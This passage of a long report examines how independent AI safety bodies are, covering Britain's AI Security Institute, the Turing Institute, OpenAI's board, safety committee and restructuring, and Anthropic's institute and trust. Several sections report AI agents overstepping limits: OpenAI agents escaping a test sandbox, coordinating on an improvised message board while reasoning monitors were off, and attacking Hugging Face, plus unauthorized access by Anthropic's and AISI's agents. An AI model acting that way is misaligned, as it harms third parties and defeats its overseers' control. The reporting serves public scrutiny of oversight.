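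Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject that the founding document had included. The narrowing was partial, since Kyle kept loss of human control on the list and wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Research on how AI affects people also continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test, in five languages, based on how real users try to find out about an AI system's identity. Outsiders cannot know which studies of bias the staff would otherwise have proposed.

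Kyle publicly announced and explained his decision and wrote to Parliament about it, whereas members of the American institute's consortium learned of their new priorities a few weeks later from a revised contract. But Kyle's announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so the government narrowed its testers' remit on the same day that it became a partner of a company they test. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic asked for the narrower remit.

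### The law that never came

Labour had promised more protection than this. Its 2024 manifesto committed it to binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said the planned bill would also make AISI an arm's-length body, a public organization that ministers fund but do not run day to day. That would have given AISI some formal independence.

The bill did not appear. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on LabourList, a news site for Labour supporters, blamed competing priorities for the delay and asked the party to keep its promise. By December 2026 ministers were defending the absence of a law. When Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, suggested that developers must allow independent testing, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied that Britain could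 lose access to models built in the United States and China if it forced companies to submit to testing. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Reynolds thought that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having the companies and no rules.

The risk is real, since in June 2026 the American government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, and the order as worded covered AISI's British staff. But Reynolds was arguing against compulsory testing, and Parliament could put AISI on a statutory footing, with fixed terms for its directors and a duty to publish summaries of its tests, without obliging any company to hand over a model. Campaigners often combine the two ideas, which makes it easy for a minister to reject both at once. For example, ControlAI, a group that lobbies for strict limits on advanced AI, proposed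 turning AISI into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards.

### Money, directors and an adviser with two jobs

AISI lacks legal protection, but it has had more money than the American center. The Associated Press put the American center's yearly allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV). AISI has said that it employs more than 100 technical staff, while the American center had stopped hiring on all its teams by September 2026. AISI also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants.

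In the autumn, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported plans for a further £120 million for AISI, alongside £165 million for biosecurity and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) presented the package as a way to help British AI firms grow and to protect the country from threats. The same ministers therefore pay both to promote AI companies and to test AI models. These aims have rarely conflicted because AISI has mostly examined American models, but they would if it found that a model from a government-backed firm was dangerous.

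In June 2026 AISI had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By early September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and by November de Zoete and Burnikell were signing letters together as directors. There is no public sign that a minister forced anyone out, whereas the White House did force someone out at the American center. The appointments show that AISI's leaders usually come from close to the center of government.

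The ministers above AISI changed too. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then held posts in both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In late November AISI's website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Jade Leung has been the strongest personal link between AISI and the prime minister. She led governance work at OpenAI before helping to build AISI, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 Starmer also made her his adviser on AI. Under the terms published in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she divided her time between the two jobs and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

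She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University.

Because of these double roles, AISI's findings reached the prime minister without passing through several layers of officials. The American center had no such route when it needed one in June 2026. The drawback is that the same person helped produce the evidence and make the policy it might contradict. In thanking Leung, Narayan credited her with building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centers and other AI investment. Someone in that position has reason to play down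 a finding that would scare off investors, even if she never does. As vice-chair she no longer runs the technical work, so the conflict is milder now, but she still serves both the testers and the policymakers.

### What AISI published in 2026

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April. The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States had been given access. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), AISI found the model substantially better at offensive hacking than any it had tested before. That month, ministers wrote to British businesses about the danger. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work.

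In May AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had exceeded that trend. That month it also published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

Over the summer of 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. After finding the problem, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results.

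This is better evidence of actual independence than the Mythos report. AISI had run a test without adequate controls, which embarrassed the institute and the ministers responsible for it, and the public could read the investigation. However, two large companies were disclosing similar incidents at the time, which made it easier for AISI to admit to its own.

On December 1 AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Without human help, both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI said this was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. It also concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models' hacking ability.

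The American center published no comparable report on an American company's model that year. AISI was able to name the company and publish a damaging result while its government was trying to stay on good terms with the industry. But the finding agreed with what OpenAI already said about its models, so publishing it did not test whether AISI would contradict a developer in public.

### The letter of November 29

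AISI's most political document of the year was a four-page letter to the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated Sunday, November 29, and became public the next day. It concerns AI companies' use of their own systems to build the next generation of models. If people no longer had any part in that process, each model could build a better successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

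The directors stressed their uncertainty but thought AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise it if development continued as it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico account, adds a warning that signs of recursive self-improvement may become visible only after it has started.

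The evidence came from three years of AISI's research and from data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups had shared. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that each OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the beginning of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

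The directors also described dangers short of full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and an undetected error could affect later models. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do. But progress might slow because computing power and fresh training data are scarce and because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The directors acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' own internal estimates.

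Their modest remedy is for AISI to publish drafts of voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering how companies monitor advanced models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk. At present each developer decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limits. None of the three press accounts mentions a request for legal power to inspect a company. In October AISI had already ruled out seeking such requirements itself. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the institute's aim as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort that might later lead to formal standards.

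Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior members of Parliament on November 30 and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AISI to publish the letter and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

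AISI's owner wanted the letter published, so it is poor evidence that AISI can publish against its owner's wishes. It is better evidence of influence. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. It also cites the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised".

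### Pressure on the Turing Institute

Staff at the Alan Turing Institute were in dispute with its leaders before any minister intervened. The institute worked on a far wider range of subjects than AISI, including health, the environment and defense, and its leaders were narrowing that range and planning to cut jobs. In 2024 staff criticized the appointment of four men to senior scientific posts. That December, more than 90 employees signed a letter to the trustees expressing no confidence in the executive team.

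In July 2025, Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. He wanted the institute to make defense and national security the core of its work and build closer ties with the security and intelligence agencies. He also suggested that it needed leaders with the right background for the change. The government might review the institute's long-term funding the following year. This was a serious threat, because a research council had awarded the institute £100 million over five years in 2024.

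Kyle had no legal power to tell the trustees what to do, and they had to pursue the charity's own purposes. They could in principle have refused and looked for other money, but no other funder was likely to replace £100 million quickly. The institute replied that it was already concentrating on projects of national importance, including defense and security.

In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They raised concerns about governance and internal culture, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in early September. Kyle moved to another department in a cabinet reshuffle the next day. By then the institute had accepted that defense would be central to its future and was looking for a new head to lead a program that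 a minister had outlined.

The staff revolted over how their managers ran the institute, while the minister, Kyle, objected in his letter to what it worked on. Together, the two did more harm than either would have alone, because leaders who have lost their staff's confidence are in a weak position to resist a minister.

### Why AISI kept publishing

Kyle redirected both institutes, which makes the comparison less paradoxical than it looks. AISI turned to security five months before he asked the Turing Institute to do the same. One speech was enough to change AISI, a government unit, while changing the Turing Institute, a charity, took a letter, a threat to its funding and the departure of its chief executive. Because the minister could not simply give the charity an order, the change took longer and much of it became public, but the outcome was the same.

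AISI's usefulness to ministers explains a good deal of what happened afterward. The Mythos test gave Kendall something to offer other countries, and Burnham has built part of his G20 plan around the institute's expertise. Silencing the institute would embarrass a government that promotes its work abroad. The Turing Institute produced respected research, but it had no single product that a prime minister needed in a crisis. AISI's protection lasts only as long as ministers want what it produces. The American center was also useful to Washington, for example in assessing Chinese models, and those assessments were mainly what it remained free to publish.

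Public funding cannot be the whole explanation, because both institutes relied on it. Ministers used it differently, offering AISI more and warning the Turing Institute that it might get less. Generous funding partly protects AISI's independence, because the institute can hire people who understand the strongest models and does not depend on grants from the companies it tests. But an institute whose budget grows because ministers approve of its work has a reason to keep pleasing them.

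The argument that AISI's independence is protected by its researchers' ability to leave is plausible but rests on little evidence. Many of them could earn far more at an AI company, and some would presumably leave if ministers began to censor their reports. That would discourage censorship, but only if ministers valued the researchers' work. The Turing Institute also employed people with other options, and their open revolt did not stop the minister. It probably helped him, because it strengthened the case for new leadership.

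The simplest explanation is that AISI and its ministers have not yet had a serious public disagreement. AISI's alarming findings have mostly concerned American companies' products, and ministers have used them to argue for better cyber defenses and international agreements. The November 29 letter warned of a danger that Burnham then made a priority. The main exception is the report on AISI's own incident, after which the minister defended the institute and put the failure in context.

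A harder case would be a report that the voluntary system does not work. The directors have come close to saying so, writing that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits, but they proposed voluntary standards as the answer, which is also the government's position. They may sincerely believe that these standards are the best available route, and they may also have known which answer ministers would accept. Nothing AISI has published settles why they proposed them.

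Parliament would be the natural place to put it to them, but its hold on the institute is weak. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete from the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne, who has also called for new AI safety laws, wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The delay may have been disorganization in a busy summer. Whatever the cause, if Parliament has to ask AISI for a meeting, it is in a poor position to protect the institute from the government.

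### Dependence on the companies

The remaining explanation is that companies trust AISI, which its critics see as its main weakness. Developers let AISI test unreleased models because they find its work useful and because it cannot punish them. Kyle said in Munich that the work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. This trust helps to explain why AISI has important results to publish, but not why ministers let it publish them. It also gives the companies their own influence over AISI.

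In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes the prime minister's answer and a Cabinet Office statement. Burnham said that AI poses risks to national security and may also help to solve them. The Cabinet Office described close collaboration with companies "including Anthropic" and said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. Neither quotation confirms or denies that Anthropic had withheld its model.

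The government's reply shows how the dependence works. Ministers could not order Anthropic to cooperate, and criticizing the company in public might have made cooperation less likely, so they praised the relationship and mentioned a different company's model. AISI runs the same risk whenever it publishes an unflattering report. So far it has published damaging results about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and kept testing both companies' products, which counts against the idea that it softens its findings. But a company can avoid a bad report entirely by declining to provide its model.

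The letter of November 29 also relied on this goodwill. Its most striking figures, on how much research AI now does inside Anthropic and OpenAI, came from those companies, and AISI could warn the prime minister about their internal work only because they had chosen to describe it.

Personal links also make AISI's independence harder to judge. Sunak, who founded AISI, has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on that job, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, noted that as prime minister he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. Leung came to AISI from OpenAI. These links don't prove capture, but people who know enough to run or advise such an institute often have worked, or will later work, for the companies it tests.

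*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), an article for a magazine about Parliament, described AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The government's own argument against a law makes its position harder. If Reynolds is right that compulsion would drive the companies away, AISI can keep its access only while the companies think its tests are worth having, and ministers who value that access have a reason to discourage anything that might end it.

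## Safety bodies inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike AISI, a company's own safety body does not have to ask for access to models. But the company holds all six levers of control over the body and can close it. Google dissolved an advisory council nine days after announcing it. OpenAI, by contrast, gave a nonprofit board the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. When the board used that power, the dismissal lasted less than five days.

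### Google's advisory council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists among the members a behavioral economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions. The council could advise but had no power over any product.

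Within a week one member had turned down the invitation and Google employees were petitioning to remove another, James, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. They objected to her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google ended the council on April 4, before it had met, writing that it "can't function as we wanted".

Google closed the council because opposition from its own staff had made it hard to keep. The council had produced no awkward findings that Google might have wanted to hide. Google had chosen the members by itself, so no outside group had a reason to defend them, and no charter required the company to let the council finish its year.

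### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors could earn up to 100 times what they invested, with any profit above that going to the nonprofit.

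OpenAI's nonprofit had legal control of the company but few people or resources of its own. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By late 2023, its six board members oversaw a company with about 770 employees. Microsoft, the company's partner, had committed some $13 billion but had no board seat.

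### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and Brockman resigned that day.

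By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary.

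No court overturned the dismissal, and the directors had acted within their rights. But they controlled only the legal entity, and most of the company's value lay in its staff and computing power. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a license to OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house. The employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive Altman's departure. Investors had no vote, but they pressed for his return. The board could have kept him out only by letting the company fall apart. Toner told executives that even this could be consistent with the mission, according to the New York Times, but few people whose jobs were at stake agreed.

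The directors weakened their position by giving no public example of what Altman had done. Toner said in a podcast interview the following May that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. If so, the board depended for its facts on the person it was overseeing. OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and in March 2024 it published a summary, which blamed a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board was defending safety or had fallen out with its chief executive.

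Few AI institutes have had as much formal independence as that board. It could replace the head of the company and was free to ignore shareholders. But it did not control the staff or the money, which determined the outcome.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out, within four years, how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

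OpenAI's promise counted only computing power it had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. It set no timetable, and nobody outside the company could check the figures. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%.

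Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team and described the change as integrating its work across the company's research. The team had been the only group with a public promise attached to it, so outsiders no longer had a figure to ask OpenAI about. There is still a reasonable argument for having safety researchers work alongside the people who build the models.

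On May 28, eleven days after news that the team had been broken up, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was a member, so he would help judge his own company's safety decisions. He left the committee that September, when the board turned it into a standing oversight body with the power to delay releases. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

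### The restructuring of October 2025

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's dismissal and return. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its owners. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, points out that the charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

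The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024. In 2025, under pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

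The final deal took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's share at roughly 27% and that of employees and other investors at 47%. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange, the deal removed the limits on investors' profits.

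The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that only it holds. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a non-exclusive right to remove them. The foundation's board may give up the shares, but it would have to tell Bonta's office 21 days before agreeing to change or remove the rights attached to them.

The attorneys general obtained about twenty commitments in return for not objecting. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the ones that matter most for safety:

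- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information.
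- Within a year, a second director must serve on the foundation's board alone.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree, the foundation decides what it needs.
- The company must report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission.

California can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. In 2023, by contrast, nobody outside OpenAI had a clear way to enforce the board's authority over the company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organize the opposition, counted the committee's powers and the rule about considering only the mission as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

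Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It had tried to do so once, in November 2023. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the foundation's independence. From the start, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance", which is also what results when an independent overseer disagrees with the business it oversees.

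### The Safety and Security Committee in 2026

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

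That testimony, given under oath, told outsiders more than they had known before. It did not cover which models the committee delayed, for how long or because of what risk, and no public evidence shows that the committee has ever refused a release outright. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked for little that the company was reluctant to give.

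On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the most serious incident that developers and AISI disclosed that summer. Agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The company has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

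It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's clearest power, stopping a release, was no use here because the trouble arose while the company was testing unreleased models. The agreement also lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but overseeing development requires people who follow the daily work, and the committee consists of part-time board members. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them, although it has hired staff to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization".

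Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI potentially in breach of three commitments, which cover putting the mission first in safety decisions, resources for the foundation, and a majority of independent directors. The group had fought the restructuring, and it often bases its verdicts on a lack of public information. It did judge that OpenAI was keeping its promise to let the committee delay models. Its complaint about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, is easy to check. The framework dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's right to stop a release. OpenAI has promised to update it.

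New appointments have both increased and reduced the overlap between the two boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026, as the company prepared for a possible stock market listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation named Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had stayed on at the American center, as its second separate director. He also joined the safety committee.

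Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published that day, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job, so the American center can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate models.

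*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' review of the deal's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum because only two of the foundation's eleven directors sit outside the company's board. The whole foundation board decides who serves on the committee, so the majority, who also have duties to the company's shareholders, could replace Kolter or Christiano. But the foundation must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

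The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an essay on November 30 under Altman's and Brockman's names. In it, the company said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause would be the strongest evidence so far that the committee works if the committee asked for it. If management decided alone, the pause shows that management was willing to slow down, but not that the committee can restrain it.

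### What OpenAI's economists could publish

The committee deals with dangerous models. OpenAI also employs economists who study how AI affects jobs and productivity, but no attorney general has secured protection for them.

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of the economic research team had left in the preceding months partly because of this change. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and in effect serving as the company's advocacy arm.

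Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in an internal memo. He argued that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it releases AI as well as studying it, it should build solutions and not only point out problems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

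Nobody in the story identified a paper that OpenAI had suppressed, and most of the sources were anonymous. Still, Cunningham's complaint is specific, and Kwon's answer does not contradict it. A unit that must offer a solution to every problem it reports will publish less about problems that have none. OpenAI was entitled to change its economists' task, but the public learned of the change from people who had left. Readers of the team's earlier papers had no way to know that the rules had changed.

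### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced its own research institute on March 11, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder who had been head of public policy, leads it under the new title of head of public benefit. It combines three existing teams: one that stress-tests models for dangerous abilities, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks the economy. Anthropic promised that the institute would report "candidly" on what it learned.

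The institute started with about 30 people, and Clark expected the number to double every year, according to Field's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. One of the first was Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

Anthropic has not published a budget for the institute or a rule on who approves its papers. Clark told Field that the company divides most of its computing power week by week according to what seems most important, so the institute has no fixed share. OpenAI made a more precise promise to its Superalignment team but did not keep it, and a vague arrangement that works would be better than that.

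Field also asked what would happen if the institute's findings made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the founders share similar values about public disclosure, and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the week before that openness was important even when it caused bad publicity. This assurance depends on the views of the people currently in charge. Clark also gave a commercial reason, saying that customers buy trust and that safety research is "not a cost center but a profit center". This gives Anthropic a motive to publish unflattering results when candor wins customers, but not when the results would drive customers away.

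Anthropic has made a stronger promise to outside researchers. In the spring of 2026 it let research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the nonprofit evaluator METR, run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic limited its right of review to privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that could help people break its rules (Anthropic 2026). Under the contracts, the researchers may publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. "Confidential information" could be interpreted broadly, but an outside researcher who runs into trouble can at least point to a contract. Anthropic has published no equivalent for the institute's own staff.

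A report from the institute that AI is becoming dangerously capable would be weak evidence that it can publish findings harmful to Anthropic, because Anthropic has made that argument for years and asks governments to act on it. Stronger evidence would be a study that found a problem with Claude itself, for instance that it made users more emotionally dependent than rival products did, or that businesses cut junior jobs after buying it. The evidence would be stronger still if the institute published the study before journalists or competitors had the story, and if the researchers still had their staff and computing power a year later. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so such a study could now also affect its stock price.

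Anthropic reported in late July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. Like AISI's report on its own agents, this is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because OpenAI had disclosed a much worse incident nine days earlier.

In May the institute published research questions in four areas, which it had drawn up with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints part of the company's board. Anthropic (2026) intends to revise this agenda. Outsiders can compare later versions with the first to see which questions were dropped, and can ask about any announced study that never appears. Honest answers about emotional dependence, the loss of entry-level jobs and the speed at which AI improves itself might cost the company money.

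### The case for keeping safety work in-house

The companies' strongest argument is that only insiders can see some facts. Anthropic's staff can watch their own engineering jobs change and measure how much AI speeds up their research. AISI relied on such figures when it warned the British prime minister in November 2026. An in-house team also sees a model during training, when it is easiest to change, while a government tester usually gets a nearly finished version for a limited time.

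Anthropic's experiment with outside researchers gives the argument some support. Its own analysts refine a question over several weeks, checking how the software sorts conversations and rewording the question when the categories come out wrong. The outside teams could not do this, because each new round of results would have needed another privacy review. They practiced on a public collection of conversations instead, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic found that the exercise was slow by its usual standards and took a lot of staff time. But the outside groups pursued research that Anthropic admits it would not have thought of.

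An internal body can also act quickly. Kolter's committee could delay a model by asking a question, without needing a statute, a court or a negotiation over access. It can see trade secrets that a company would never give to a rival or a foreign government.

The argument assumes that a company builds a strong safety body and listens to it, but few companies have committed to doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may have better checks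 in practice, but staff who lose an argument with management can appeal only to the written ones.

Being close to the models did not help OpenAI notice the Hugging Face attack. Its employees had the models, the logs and the expertise, and they saw agents exchanging messages as early as May, but they did not understand what it meant, and it was the victim who raised the alarm. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that OpenAI had agreed to let four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company.

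## Trusts set up by Anthropic and Meta

Google could close its advisory council within days because it could take back everything it had given the council. A trust is meant to prevent this. One party gives property to trustees, who must use it as the trust's founding document directs. If the transfer is irrevocable, the giver cannot reclaim the property, even if its managers are replaced or change their minds. A company that expects commercial pressure later can therefore give up some control while it is still willing to. Anthropic gave its trustees voting shares, and Meta gave its trustees money.

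How much a trust achieves depends on its founding document. A long-lasting trust usually needs a way to amend its terms, and whoever can amend them can undo the arrangement. Someone must also be able to sue the trustees if they ignore their instructions. The heirs can do that in a family trust, but a trust for a purpose, such as the good of humanity, has no heirs. Delaware law, which applies where Anthropic is incorporated, therefore lets the document name who may enforce such a trust.

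### The design of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who would balance profit against its public purpose when their decisions had consequences "far beyond Anthropic".

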